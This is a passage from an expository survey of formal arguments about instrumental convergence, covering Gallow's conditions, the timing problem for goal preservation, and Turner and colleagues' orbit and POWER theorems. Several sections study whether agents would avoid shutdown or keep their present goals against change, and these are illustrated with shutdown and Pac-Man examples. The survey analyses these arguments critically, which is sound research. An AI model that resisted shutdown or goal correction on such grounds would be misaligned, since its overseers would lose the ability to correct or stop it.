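Tarsney's three conditions leave many choices without a predictable majority. Gallow makes narrower assumptions about an agent's desires, and these settle some of the choices that Tarsney's leave open. Gallow also assigns a utility to each of finitely many outcomes, though the utilities can be any real numbers. They must meet four conditions:

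- **Continuity**: each outcome's utility has a continuous distribution, so no exact value has positive probability.
- **Equal means**: every outcome has the same expected utility, μ.
- **Mean-symmetry**: each outcome's utility is as likely to lie at least x above μ as at least x below it.
- **Independence**: learning how much the agent values some outcomes gives no information about how much it values the others.

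Gallow calls desires that meet these conditions "sampled randomly", but an agent with such desires is not always a random agent in Tarsney's sense. Gallow's conditions allow one outcome's utility to range from 0 to 1 and another's only from 0.4 to 0.6, which Tarsney's permutation symmetry forbids. Conversely, Tarsney's conditions allow a population of mostly hard-to-please agents, which mean-symmetry rules out. A perfectly hard-to-please agent gives one outcome utility 1 and the rest 0. In a population of such agents with three outcomes, each outcome has a mean utility of 1/3, and its utility is 2/3 above the mean in a third of cases and 1/3 below it in the rest. Independent uniform utilities meet both sets of conditions.

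Gallow's sense of convergence is also weaker, since an act on a menu of n counts as convergent if its probability is above 1/n. With two acts, the threshold is one half, as in strict convergence. With more acts, a convergent act may still be very unlikely. Gallow points out that a person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to pick either. The argument from power-seeking to existential risk, as Thorstad reconstructs it, requires a much stronger convergence thesis than one that gives a probability just above 1/n.

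The 1/n threshold also depends on how many acts are available. Suppose travellers choose between a coast ticket and a mountain ticket, and nobody values the two destinations equally. Each ticket has a share of 50%, so neither is convergent. Now add a ticket that leads to either destination with probability 1/2. Nobody buys it, because everyone prefers one of the certain tickets. The first two tickets keep their shares of 50%, but the threshold falls to one third, so both become convergent.

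### Even odds between any two acts

Gallow proves that under the four conditions, any two single acts with different expected consequences are equally likely to be the better one. A single act here means one that produces a fixed lottery and leaves no further choices. Gallow's proof uses characteristic functions, but we can reach the same result by pairing each utility function with its mirror image. The mirror image of u gives each outcome the utility

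u*(o) = 2μ − u(o)

so an outcome that was 0.2 above the mean is now 0.2 below it. The expected utility of every lottery is reflected in the same way, from u(l) to 2μ − u(l). An agent that prefers the first act therefore has a mirror image that prefers the second. Mean-symmetry and independence together make the two agents equally likely.

So no single act can have a share above one half, however many acts are available. An agent chooses an act only if it likes that act at least as much as every alternative, and it has even odds of preferring the act to any given alternative. If seeking power were a single act with fixed consequences, Gallow's conditions would never make an agent more likely than not to choose it.

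Several readers of an online draft of Gallow's paper objected to independence, because an agent would probably value similar worlds similarly. One suggested a Gaussian process instead, in which utilities are normally distributed but those of similar outcomes can be correlated. Gallow defended the original distribution as the most natural one and asked critics to propose a better one. The suggested change would not affect the even odds if all outcomes have the same mean, because a joint normal distribution then gives mirror images equal probability even when the utilities are correlated.

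### What mean-symmetry adds

The surprise ticket leads to the coast, the mountains and home with probabilities (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Another ticket never leads home and has probabilities (1/2, 1/2, 0). Under Gallow's conditions, an agent is equally likely to prefer either ticket.

Perfectly hard-to-please travellers want only one destination. If it is the coast or the mountains, they buy the never-home ticket, which raises their chance of getting there from 1/3 to 1/2. If it is home, they buy the surprise ticket. They therefore favour the never-home ticket by 2 to 1. Perfectly easy-to-please travellers want only to avoid one destination. If it is home, they buy the never-home ticket. If it is the coast or the mountains, they buy the surprise ticket, so they favour the surprise ticket by 2 to 1.

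| Population | Surprise ticket | Never-home ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Independent uniform utilities | 50% | 50% |
| Perfectly hard to please | 33% | 67% |
| Perfectly easy to please | 67% | 33% |
| Half hard to please, half easy to please | 50% | 50% |
| Mean-symmetric but not independent | 42% | 58% |

The hard-to-please and easy-to-please populations are mirror images, so an equal mixture restores even odds. In the last row, half the travellers have the utilities 0, 0.2 and 1 in random order, and the other half have 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Each destination is equally likely to have any of the six values, so its utility is mean-symmetric. But no traveller has the utilities (1, 0.8, 0), the mirror image of (0, 0.2, 1). Mean-symmetry for each outcome separately therefore does not guarantee even odds.

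One could defend these assumptions by saying that if we know nothing about an agent, we have no more reason to expect it to be hard to please than easy to please. However, symmetry about a mean depends on the choice of scale, just as uniformity does. For example, uniformly drawn numbers are distributed symmetrically about their mean, but their squares are not.

Adding mean-symmetry and independence to Tarsney's conditions lets us predict more choices. In the earlier choice with three destinations, the veto ticket was better than the boost ticket whenever r, the position of the middle outcome between the worst and the best, was above 1/3. Under these conditions, r is equally likely to be above or below 1/2, so it is above 1/3 more than half the time, and most travellers buy the veto ticket. With four outcomes, travellers are equally likely to buy either ticket, and with five or more, the boost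 ticket is more popular.

Even the combined conditions do not allow a complete ranking that is weakly convergent. Suppose a preference ticket lets travellers rank the three destinations and takes them to their first choice with probability 0.58, their second with probability 0.40 and their third with probability 0.02. This ticket is better than the combined ticket, which lets travellers use either the veto or the boost, if r is between 0.1 and 0.8, and worse outside that range. With independent uniform utilities, 70% of travellers buy the preference ticket. If utilities are still independent but nearly always lie within 0.05 of either 0 or 1, about 82% buy the combined ticket.

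### Acts that leave less to chance

Even odds between every pair of acts do not imply equal shares on a longer menu. Gallow shows this for utilities that are independent and normally distributed, with the same mean and the same standard deviation σ. An act's expected utility is a weighted average of these utilities, so its variance across agents is

σ² · (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

where the weights are the probabilities of the outcomes. The sum of squares is 1 for an act with a certain outcome, 1/2 for an act with two equally likely outcomes and 1/3 for an act with three. Averaging over more outcomes makes very high and very low values rarer. An act that leaves less to chance therefore has a better chance of being the best act on the menu, and also of being the worst.

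Gallow illustrates this with three acts whose expected utilities have bell curves of different widths. The agent chooses the act with the widest curve about 38% of the time, the next about 33% and the narrowest about 29%. We get similar figures if the acts have one, two and three equally likely outcomes, with no outcome in common:

| Population | One certain outcome | Two equally likely outcomes | Three equally likely outcomes |
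|---|---|---|---|
| Independent normal utilities | 37.5% | 32.4% | 30.1% |
| Perfectly hard to please | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| Perfectly easy to please | 41.7% | 33.3% | 25.0% |

The order reverses for hard-to-please agents. They want just one of the six outcomes, and the act with three possible outcomes is the most likely to include it. A bias towards leaving less to chance therefore depends on the distribution, so it is not convergent in Tarsney's sense.

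It also depends on independence. Suppose an act has a hundred equally likely outcomes. Its expected utility has a standard deviation of only 0.1σ if the outcomes' utilities are independent, but about 0.95σ if each pair has a correlation of 0.9. That is nearly as large as for an act with one certain outcome, because an agent that cares little about the differences between the outcomes is little affected by which one occurs.

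Gallow also proves that, under the four conditions, the agent chooses any given act on a menu of n with probability at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. The act has a 50% chance of beating the first alternative. If it does, its expected utility is probably high, so its chance of beating the next one is at least 50%, and so on. An act with a huge number of equally likely outcomes comes close to this minimum. Its expected utility is almost always close to μ, so it is best only when every other act's expected utility is below μ.

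The result about leaving less to chance and this lower limit both require that each outcome can follow from only one act. In the first railway example, the direct train and the two plans that go through the junction share outcomes. With independent uniform utilities, one traveller in six chooses the coast line from the junction, which is below the 25% limit.

Gallow sees no reason to think that gaining resources or technology generally leaves less to chance. An agent that enhances its own cognition may leave more to chance, since it can't easily predict what it will choose once it can think better. A reader of the draft suggested that the bias would favour eliminating other agents, because a world without them would be more predictable. Gallow answered that trying to eliminate people might leave more to chance than leaving them alone, because the plan would depend on how they responded.

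### Complete plans and first steps

Many acts leave further choices open, and Gallow considers two ways of handling those choices. A resolute chooser picks the best complete plan at the start and keeps to it, even if another act later looks better. A sophisticated chooser reasons backwards, working out what it would choose at each later point and taking those choices as given when it decides what to do now.

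In Gallow's example "Take or Wait", an agent can take the day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's prize. With five prizes there are five plans, each guaranteed to end with a different prize, and four of them begin with waiting. If the agent's desires are independent and identically distributed, a resolute chooser is equally likely to prefer any of the five plans, so it waits with probability 4/5. A sophisticated chooser compares the first prize with the best of the other four. The first prize is the best of all five with probability 1/5, so this agent also waits with probability 4/5.

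This bias towards having more choices later needs much weaker assumptions than the bias towards leaving less to chance. Permutation symmetry alone makes each prize equally likely to be the favourite. Ties can lower the share of agents that wait, but 60% of perfectly easy-to-please agents still do. Most agents of this kind are indifferent and toss a coin.

The two kinds of chooser can behave differently if someone has already predicted their choices. In "Pay for Ignorance", the sophisticated agent gave up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing a prediction and expected to end up with 9. A resolute agent keeps the 90, hands over one paperclip as planned even after hearing the prediction, and can expect to end up with 99. Gallow notes that an agent able to bind its future self, as Ulysses did by having himself tied to the mast, would behave like a resolute chooser.

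A reader of the draft objected that the result about even odds compares complete plans, while instrumental convergence concerns first steps. The first railway example shows the difference. If utilities are independent and uniform, each of the two plans through the junction has an even chance of beating the direct train. But 62.5% of travellers go to the junction, because they can choose the better of the two.

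The reader's own example is an agent that makes a million small changes to a world described by a thousand numbers. The agent could instead start by improving its technology, which would make each later change ten times as large. Gallow replied that there may be more plans that begin by seeking power, but they may also leave more to chance, and that it was hard to say which effect would be larger. The reader then removed both effects by making the world fully predictable and keeping the number of available actions the same.

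In that version, the technology gives no advantage if the agent values every possible history independently and according to the same distribution, because equal numbers of plans begin with each act and every plan is equally likely to be the best. The technology helps if the agent values similar states similarly, because larger changes then give it access to a wider range of values. The objection about first steps is therefore much stronger when combined with the objection to independence.

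### More choices without a better chance of survival

Gallow's Russian roulette example separates a bias towards more choices from a bias towards survival. In a shorter version, an agent can stop at once, play one round or play two, with a one in six chance of death in each round. The game can end in five ways, and the agent dies in two of them. If the agent's utilities for these outcomes are independent and normally distributed, with the same mean and standard deviation, it plays at least one round with probability 64%.

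Gallow's version assumes that a resolute chooser is equally likely to pick any plan. There are three plans here, so the probability of stopping at once would be one third. The actual probability is slightly higher because the outcome of stopping at once doesn't depend on chance.

We can learn less from the example about survival as a means to other ends, because the safe option ends the game and leaves the surviving agent nothing to choose. Under the distribution, the agent also has no more reason to dislike an ending in which it dies than any other ending. If survival let the agent do things that a dead agent could not, the bias towards more choices could favour survival. Gallow accepts that surviving and having more choices may coincide in particular decisions.

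### Keeping one's present desires

Gallow finds the desire to keep one's present goals the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* presents the usual argument in a very strong form, claiming that an agent that cares only about maximising its utility function will never take an action it can predict would alter that function.

Gallow reaches a weaker conclusion by considering an agent that can either keep its desires and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will predictably lead it to choose a. From the agent's present point of view, changing its desires therefore removes b as an option.

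If the agent cares only about which of the two it gets, this is the earlier choice between a menu of two outcomes and a menu of one, so 75% of agents keep their desires if a and b never tie. A small drawback to keeping them would again make the indifferent half change them.

The result holds even if the agent cares about the change itself, so that it values getting a with changed desires differently from getting a with its present ones. Changing its desires then gives it one outcome, while keeping them gives it the better of two others. If the three utilities are independent and identically distributed, it keeps its desires with probability 2/3.

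In other decisions, agents have good reason to change their desires. If an agent could get a reward only by accepting new desires, and keeping its present ones would lead to either a or b, one agent in three would value the reward most and accept the change. Gallow also imagines an agent that wants to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, although pressing it makes the agent want to press the right one instead. It can't serve its present goal without changing it. Gallow therefore claims only that, in a great many decisions, agents are more likely to keep their desires than to change them.

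Keeping one's desires in this sense doesn't require staying alive, because the bias is only against changing them. A reader of the draft suggested that an agent that dies has failed to preserve its goal. Gallow replied that such an agent has not retained its desires, but has not changed them either.

### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler argue against goal preservation by distinguishing means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Instrumental convergence concerns only means-rationality. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

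In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she abandons this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a friend's cake. Nobody had offered her cake on Monday, so she had not yet failed to act on the goal. By Tuesday she no longer has it, so refusing the cake does not conflict with any of her goals. They conclude that she is never means-irrational.

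An obvious objection is that Ronya is irrational on Monday, when she still has the goal and knowingly ensures that she will fail to achieve it. Southan, Ward and Semler call this the delay objection. They accept that it would normally be irrational for an agent to deprive itself of means it will need later, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the agent no longer has the goal by the time the failure happens.

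A critic in the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* replies with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and Marian will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic argues that she is irrational when she decides not to press it. An agent is means-irrational if it fails to take a necessary means to a goal it has, whether or not it still has the goal when the failure occurs. Marian must keep her goal to get the wall painted, and she still wants it painted when she decides not to press the button.

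Other participants put the disagreement in terms of utility functions. Let V₀ be the function that represents the agent's present goal, Vₜ the one that represents its goal at time t, and sₜ the state of the world at that time. An agent could maximise the expected value of either of these sums:

V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + … + V₀(sₙ)

V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + … + Vₙ(sₙ)

With the first sum, the agent judges the whole future by its present goal, so Marian presses the button. With the second, it judges each state by the goal it will have at the time, so a wall that stays white doesn't count as a loss once Marian has stopped caring about it. One participant points out that an agent maximising the second sum would want to give itself very easy goals.

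Southan rejects both descriptions, claiming only that agents would not be instrumentally irrational if they changed their goals. This claim does not assume that agents seek satisfaction or predict that they will change their goals. Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely and so is usually instrumentally rational, and that AI systems might preserve their goals for other reasons. For example, people might build systems that care about their goals in the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder. But goal preservation would then be a fact about those particular systems and would not follow from instrumental rationality alone.

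Marian's case is a strong reply if having a goal means wanting the world to be a certain way, regardless of what one will want later. Tarsney and Gallow both assume this in their models, where agents judge every outcome by their present utilities. Such an agent will press the button if it prefers a blue wall and has no other reason to avoid pressing it, so the timing problem does not refute Gallow's result. The timing problem is more convincing for goals that matter to an agent only while it has them, as Ronya's wish for cake might. An agent with only goals of this kind could follow its present goals fully without resisting an attempt to replace them.

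## Counting permutations of a reward function

Gallow can predict more choices than Tarsney by assuming more about how desires are distributed. Turner and colleagues instead do not commit to any one distribution. They take one reward function, rearrange its rewards in every possible way and count how many of the rearrangements favour each action.

Suppose an AI system can either shut down, which leads to one final state, or carry on and choose between two others, A and B. The three final states have rewards of 3, 1 and 0 in some order.

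| Shutdown | A | B | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | shut down |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | shut down |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | carry on |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | carry on |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | carry on |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | carry on |

Carrying on is better in four of the six arrangements. The count is the same for any three different rewards, because A or B has the highest reward in four of the arrangements. If two rewards are equal, only three arrangements are distinct. With rewards of 3, 0 and 0, carrying on is better in two arrangements and shutdown is better in one. With 3, 3 and 0, carrying on is better in one arrangement and the actions are equally good in the other two. So for any rewards, shutdown is never better in more arrangements than carrying on.

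### Rewards along the way

The paper's setting is the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. It has finitely many states and actions, and each action in a given state leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. A reward function R assigns a number to every state, which the agent collects each time it is there. In a final state, which it can never leave, it collects the same reward at every step from then on. A policy specifies an action for each state, and its value from a starting state s₀ is

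V(s₀) = R(s₀) + γ·E[R(s₁)] + γ²·E[R(s₂)] + …

where E stands for an expected value and γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.5, a reward three steps away counts for an eighth of an immediate one. As γ approaches 1, the first few steps matter less and less compared with the long run.

We can also describe a policy by how often it visits each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's value is then the sum of each state's reward multiplied by its discounted visits, just as expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The set of visit distributions available after an action plays the same role as the set of lotteries in a subtree. Tarsney calls this paper the closest precedent for his positive results and says the most important difference is the setting. His agents care only about the outcome at the end of a finite tree, while the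 agents in this paper follow an endless path and collect rewards along the way.

That difference can reverse a count. Suppose that carrying on takes the agent through a "running" state for one step before it reaches A or B, so there are five states including the start. If γ is 0.5, shutdown is better whenever

R(shutdown) > ½·R(running) + ½·max(R(A), R(B))

The rewards 20, 19, 17, 13 and 0 can be assigned to the five states in 120 ways. Shutdown is better in 70 of them and carrying on in only 50. Most of these rewards are high, so having a choice between A and B adds little to the agent's return, while a low reward in the running state reduces it a lot. If γ is close enough to 1, the running state's reward no longer affects which option is better, and carrying on is better in 80 of the 120 assignments.

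### Orbits and the majority relation

The orbit of a reward function is the set of versions we can get by permuting the states. The table above lists an orbit with six members. A probability distribution over reward functions has an orbit too. If an observer is 90% sure that shutdown has the highest reward, the orbit of the observer's distribution also includes distributions under which A has a 90% chance of having the highest reward, and others under which B does.

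Turner and colleagues use orbits to define "most". Let f and g be two quantities that depend on a distribution D, such as the probabilities that each of two actions is optimal. Then f is at least as great as g for most distributions in a class if, for every D in the class,

(number of D′ in the orbit of D with f(D′) > g(D′)) ≥ (number with f(D′) < g(D′))

A single reward function counts as a distribution that gives it probability 1. The requirement applies to each orbit separately, so it doesn't depend on how likely one orbit is compared with another. But each member of an orbit counts once, so the count can't be interpreted as a probability by an observer who has reason to think some permutations are more likely than others, perhaps from knowing what the agent's designers wanted.

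Thorstad calls this approach the Orbital Markov Model and notes that most later power-seeking theorems build on it. Thorstad mentions one model that does not, an earlier one by Benson-Tilsen and Soares in which an agent allocates resources across separate regions.

The same count applies to preferences not expressed as numbers. If an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, permuting the outcomes in its preference ordering permutes its utility function in the same way. Shifting or stretching a utility function does not change the preferences it represents, but no two members of its orbit can differ in this way, because they contain the same numbers in different orders. The orbit of the ordering therefore matches the orbit of the utility function one to one, and the same fraction of each favours carrying on.

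### When one set of options contains a copy of another

Checking every orbit directly would be impossible, so the theorems rely on a structural feature of the environment: whether one set of visit distributions contains a copy of another. It does if some permutation of the states turns the second set into part of the first. The permutation must leave each state in place or swap it with one other. Tarsney's permuted inclusion turned out to need the same restriction, and the two ideas are otherwise nearly the same.

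In the five-state example, carrying on does not contain a copy of shutting down if γ is below 1. Shutting down puts all the weight after the start on one state, while carrying on splits it between two, and no permutation can change that. We can restore the match by adding a "powering down" state that the agent passes through before shutdown. Swapping powering down with running, and shutdown with A, then turns the shutdown plan into the plan that ends in A, and carrying on has one extra plan, which ends in B.

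The paper's main results are as follows:

- **Proposition 6.6** compares two states. If the options at one contain a copy of the options at the other, the first has at least as much POWER for most distributions with bounded rewards.
- **Proposition 6.9** compares two actions, a and b, in the same state, where the options after a contain a copy of the options after b. For most bounded distributions, a leads to at least as much POWER as b, provided that the agent can't return to its present state after taking b. For most distributions of any kind, a is at least as likely to be optimal as b, provided that the agent can reach the states that follow either action only by taking a or b now.
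- **Theorem 6.13** concerns agents that maximise their average reward per step, and so care only about the share of time they eventually spend in each state. If one set of these long-run distributions contains a copy of another, optimal policies end up in the first set at least as often for most distributions. The condition is that any other long-run option that could be uniquely best must share no states with either set.

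The two propositions hold for every discount rate, but they require options that match step by step. With the powering-down state included, carrying on is at least as likely to be optimal for most distributions, however patient the agent is. Theorem 6.13 doesn't depend on the intermediate steps, so it also covers the original version, but only for agents that don't discount.

The condition that states be reached only through a or b prevents a third action from interfering. In the earlier railway example, adding a ticket straight home drew travellers away from the junction but not from the direct train, which made the direct train the more popular of the two. Proposition 6.9 does not apply to that example because home can be reached through all three options.

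A corollary of Theorem 6.13 applies to any state where the agent could remain forever, such as shutdown. If there is at least one other such state, then for most distributions an average-optimal policy is at least as likely to end up somewhere else as in the given state. If there are at least two others, it is false that for most distributions the policy is at least as likely to end up in the given state as somewhere else. The paper applies this reasoning to the video game Pac-Man, with rewards on states instead of the usual score. Being caught by a ghost leads to one final state, while surviving keeps many others available, so most reward functions have an optimal policy that avoids immediate death.

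### POWER and detours

POWER measures how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the value of the best policy from s, and the average is over the distribution of reward functions. The formula leaves out the current state's reward, since the agent can't change which state it is already in. The factor in front puts the result on the same scale as the reward for a single state.

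Suppose the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A state that offers no choice has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward. If the agent can move straight to any of k final states, the state's POWER is k/(k + 1), the expected value of the highest of k draws. The running state therefore has a POWER of 2/3 and shutdown has 1/2. Waiting reduces POWER. One of the paper's drafts compares a state that offers a choice of two final states at once with a state that offers a choice of three after a delay of one step:

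| Options | POWER | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two final states, no delay | 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Three final states, one step's delay | 1/2 + γ/4 | 0.625 | 0.725 | 0.750 |

The larger choice gives more POWER only if γ is above 2/3.

An action that leads to more POWER can be less likely to be optimal, so it isn't true by definition that optimal agents seek POWER. In an example from the paper's appendix, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3, yet the first is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. The earlier choice between trade school and college has the same form, since trade school would only be a detour for most students.

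The discrepancy arises because POWER is an average over goals, while each agent acts on its own goal. Maximising such an average makes sense for an agent that doesn't yet know what it will want. One draft describes an agent that receives tasks from a known distribution, with free time between them. In that time it should go to the state with the highest average value, as a taxi driver without a passenger might wait somewhere central. An agent that already has its task should start on it.

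POWER also assumes that the agent can find the best policy. The appendix points out that under some policy the reader picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that the reader has the power to win. In a more formal example, an agent has an astronomical number of actions. In one state, half the actions lead to one final state and half to another. In a second state, one action leads to one final state, one leads to another, and all the rest lead to a third. If rewards are uniformly distributed, the second state has more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3. But an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never discover the two rare actions, and without them it can expect a reward of only 1/2. The paper therefore defines a variant of POWER that depends on the policies an agent would actually follow for each reward function.

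### How the majority relation compares with the three senses

If a distribution is permutation-symmetric, as with independent, identically distributed rewards, permuting the states leaves it unchanged, so its orbit has only one member. The majority claim then becomes a plain inequality. For Proposition 6.9, this means that action a is at least as likely to be optimal as action b. If there are only two actions, the gap between their probabilities of being optimal is H − L, the share of agents that strictly prefer the higher option minus the share that strictly prefer the lower.

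The majority relation between two actions is therefore equivalent to weak convergence. A permutation-symmetric distribution gives equal weight to the members of each orbit, so if no orbit has more members favouring b than a, H is at least as great as L. Conversely, weak convergence fails if even one orbit has more members favouring b, as we saw when defining it. Tarsney excludes biased distributions from the start, while Turner and colleagues include them but draw conclusions only about whole orbits of distributions.

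A strict version requires the reverse claim to fail. For Proposition 6.9, it fails at any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1 if a offers an extra option that is uniquely best for some reward function. One orbit in which more members favour a than b is enough to make the reverse claim fail, but strict convergence requires H to exceed L under every admissible distribution. Regularity usually ensures this. If no member of that orbit is indifferent between the actions, slightly different rewards give the same count, so regularity gives such orbits positive probability and H exceeds L.

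Extra options don't always have this effect if outcomes depend on chance and only the long run matters. Tarsney compared the lottery (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) with a choice between two other lotteries. The extra lottery was uniquely best for some agents, but every orbit was evenly split.

Absolute convergence has no counterpart in these theorems. If shutting down is the only way to reach the shutdown state, a reward function that rewards only that state always favours shutting down. This function is in the orbit of every function that rewards a single state by the same amount.

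### From measure to orbits

The definitions changed considerably between drafts. An early draft assumed deterministic transitions and rewards that are independent and identically distributed across states. It defined a set of options as instrumentally convergent if it was optimal for a larger share of reward functions. Its main theorem used the "power contribution" of a set of options, the part of the average optimal value that comes from the reward functions for which those options are best. With uniform rewards, if going through one state contributes 100 times as much as going through another, an optimal agent is at least 50 times more likely to go through it. This result is less surprising than it sounds because the contribution already reflects how often the options are best.

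A later draft replaced "instrumentally convergent" with "robustly instrumental", on the grounds that Bostrom's thesis doesn't involve limits or convergence. It defined one action as robustly instrumental compared with another if the first is more likely to be optimal. Rewards were still independent and identically distributed, but this draft proved that the structure of the environment alone can't always determine which action is more likely to be optimal. In its example, two courses of action are equally likely to be optimal if rewards are uniformly distributed. If the rewards are instead square roots of uniform numbers, one course of action is optimal with probability (10 + 3γ − 3γ²)/20, which is about 54% when γ is 0.5. Tarsney's proof that no complete ranking is weakly convergent makes a similar point about lotteries.

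The early draft said that little of interest could be proved without identical distributions, since a distribution can be tailored to make any part of an environment convergent. The final version allows tailored distributions by counting over their orbits. Its conclusions are also more cautious. The early draft concluded that the optimal far-sighted policies of most real-world reinforcement learning agents would be malign. The final version states that its results do not prove that superintelligent agents would seek power, and notes that learned policies are rarely optimal.

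### How the majority grows

The final version guarantees only that at least half of each orbit has an optimal policy that keeps more options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) strengthens this to a majority of n to 1. The opening example illustrates the argument for n = 2. Take any arrangement in which shutdown has the highest reward. Swapping that reward with A's or with B's gives two different arrangements that favour carrying on. Different starting arrangements never lead to the same result, so at least twice as many arrangements favour carrying on as favour shutdown.

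In general, the larger set must contain n separate copies of the smaller one, and the permutation that produces each copy must leave the others in place. One example in the original paper has four states in which the agent can remain, including one that represents shutdown. In that example, avoiding shutdown is guaranteed to be optimal for at least three quarters of each orbit, up from one half. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal to die immediately in Pac-Man. They also extend the results to agents that don't maximise reward.

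*The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, a blog post about the same result, describes it as a scaling law. If staying alive offers n times as many options as dying, staying alive is optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of each orbit. Suppose dying leads to a choice of 2 final states and surviving to a choice of 51. The larger set contains 25 separate copies of the smaller, with one state left over, so the bound is 25/26, or about 96.15%. The post conjectures that fractional ratios also work, which would give 51/53, or about 96.23%. For separate final states with no tied rewards, 51/53 is the exact share, because the highest reward is equally likely to be in any of them. A note added to the post in 2023 says the mathematics is correct but practically irrelevant to alignment.

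An early draft by Turner and colleagues contains a well-known figure of this kind, for a small grid from a standard AI textbook in which the agent tries to reach a goal square and avoid a penalty square. The draft shows that if rewards are independent and identically distributed over the squares, 10/11 of reward functions have optimal policies that avoid the penalty square. The grid has eleven squares, and an agent that doesn't discount goes to the one with the highest reward and stays there. Each square is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the agent ends up at the penalty square for only 1/11 of reward functions. By the same reasoning, 10/11 of reward functions have optimal policies that avoid the goal square, or any other given square.

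If the penalty square represents shutdown, and the agent will end up there unless it acts to prevent it, then prevention is optimal for 10/11 of reward functions, however complicated prevention is. This assumes no discounting, because only an agent that ignores what it loses along the way would accept any amount of preparation. It also assumes that moves are deterministic and that the agent can stay on any square.

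Majorities like these hold under every permutation-symmetric distribution, so they give a numerical bound without further assumptions about the distribution, which Tarsney does not attempt. But the bound applies only to the ratio of H to L. Suppose there are 99 final states besides shutdown, and each perfectly easy-to-please agent values one random state at 0 and the other 99 at 1. Only the 1% of agents that value shutdown at 0 strictly prefer to carry on. The other 99% are indifferent, and if they decide by coin toss, only 50.5% of all agents carry on.

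Ruling out ties increases the share of agents that prefer to carry on, but not how strongly they prefer it. If the 99 good states differ very slightly in value, 99% of agents prefer to carry on, but for 98% of all agents shutdown is almost as good as the best alternative. A small drawback or risk in carrying on would be enough to make those 98% shut down.

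## How the description of outcomes changes the result

In the counting arguments, shutdown was a single state and carrying on led to several. Those counts depend on how we choose to divide outcomes into states. For example, we could count a robot shutting down on Monday and a robot shutting down on Tuesday as one state or two. Actions raise a similar problem, because an agent might care about what it does as well as what results. We therefore have to specify what goals can be about before we can work out what most of them favour.

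### Small worlds and grand worlds

Gallow adapts a term from the statistician Leonard Savage to distinguish two ways of describing a decision. In a small-world decision, at least one outcome could follow from either of two acts, so the outcomes leave out some details, such as which act the agent chose. In a grand-world decision, each outcome can follow from only one act, and the agent may care which act it chose.

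The example "Certain and Uncertain Acts" is a small-world decision. For every outcome, the agent has an act that is sure to bring it about. It also has an uncertain act that might lead to any of them. For each certain act, there are desires that make the uncertain act better than that one, but no desires make it better than all of them, since an average of utilities can't be higher than the highest one.

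In a grand-world version, an agent might enjoy not knowing what the future will bring, and so prefer the uncertain act. Gallow proves that for any act in a grand-world decision, infinitely many sets of desires make that act uniquely best. The proof assigns a utility x to every outcome in which the agent performs the act and a lower utility y to all others, so the act is worth x and every alternative is worth y.

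Gallow thinks we should use grand-world decisions to assess Bostrom's argument, since real agents face them. Suppose an agent that wants to calculate the digits of π could take a break to put humanity's atoms to other uses. We shouldn't rule out in advance that it would prefer to keep calculating. According to Gallow, many formal studies of convergence start from small worlds instead, including those of Turner and colleagues and of Benson-Tilsen and Soares.

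In the earlier choice between a surprise ticket and a pass to any of three destinations, the result depends on what the outcomes record. If they record only the destination, there are three outcomes, and everyone with preferences takes the pass. If they also record which option was chosen, there are six, and "the coast with the pass" is a different outcome from "the coast with the surprise ticket". The table shows the pass's share under each description.

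| Population | Destination only | Destination and ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Independent uniform utilities | 100% | 83% |
| Perfectly hard to please | 100% | 50% |
| Perfectly easy to please | 100% | 75% |

Half of the hard-to-please travellers now want only one outcome, such as reaching the coast with the surprise ticket. They can't get that with the pass, so they buy the surprise ticket, which gives them a one in three chance of it.

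### Tarsney's rankings in a grand world

If outcomes record the first action, two options that start with different actions share no outcomes. Tarsney does not discuss what this does to the four rankings of power, but it follows from their definitions:

- Inclusion can't rank either option higher, because no lottery is available in both.
- Interiority can't either, because every lottery in one option gives probability zero to the outcomes of the other, which leaves neither option with an interior.
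- Permuted interiority fails for the same reason.
- Permuted inclusion can still rank them. Swapping each surprise-ticket outcome with the pass outcome for the same destination turns the surprise ticket into a lottery that the pass offers.

Permuted inclusion was only weakly convergent before, but it is strictly convergent for options that share no outcomes. Let A be the higher option, B the lower one and B′ the permuted copy of B inside A. As before, B and B′ are equally likely to be the better set, and A is at least as good as B′. Since A contains something extra, some utility functions make A better than B′. We can then give all of B's outcomes a utility between those of B′ and A, which is possible only because A doesn't share them. An agent with these utilities prefers B to B′ but still prefers A to B. As in the proof for permuted interiority, such agents have positive probability, so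 an agent is more likely to prefer A to B than B to A.

The pass's share is therefore above one half under every admissible distribution over the six outcomes, although it can be very close to one half if most travellers are hard to please. No ranking of two such options can be absolutely convergent, because there will always be some agents with preferences who like the lower-ranked option best.

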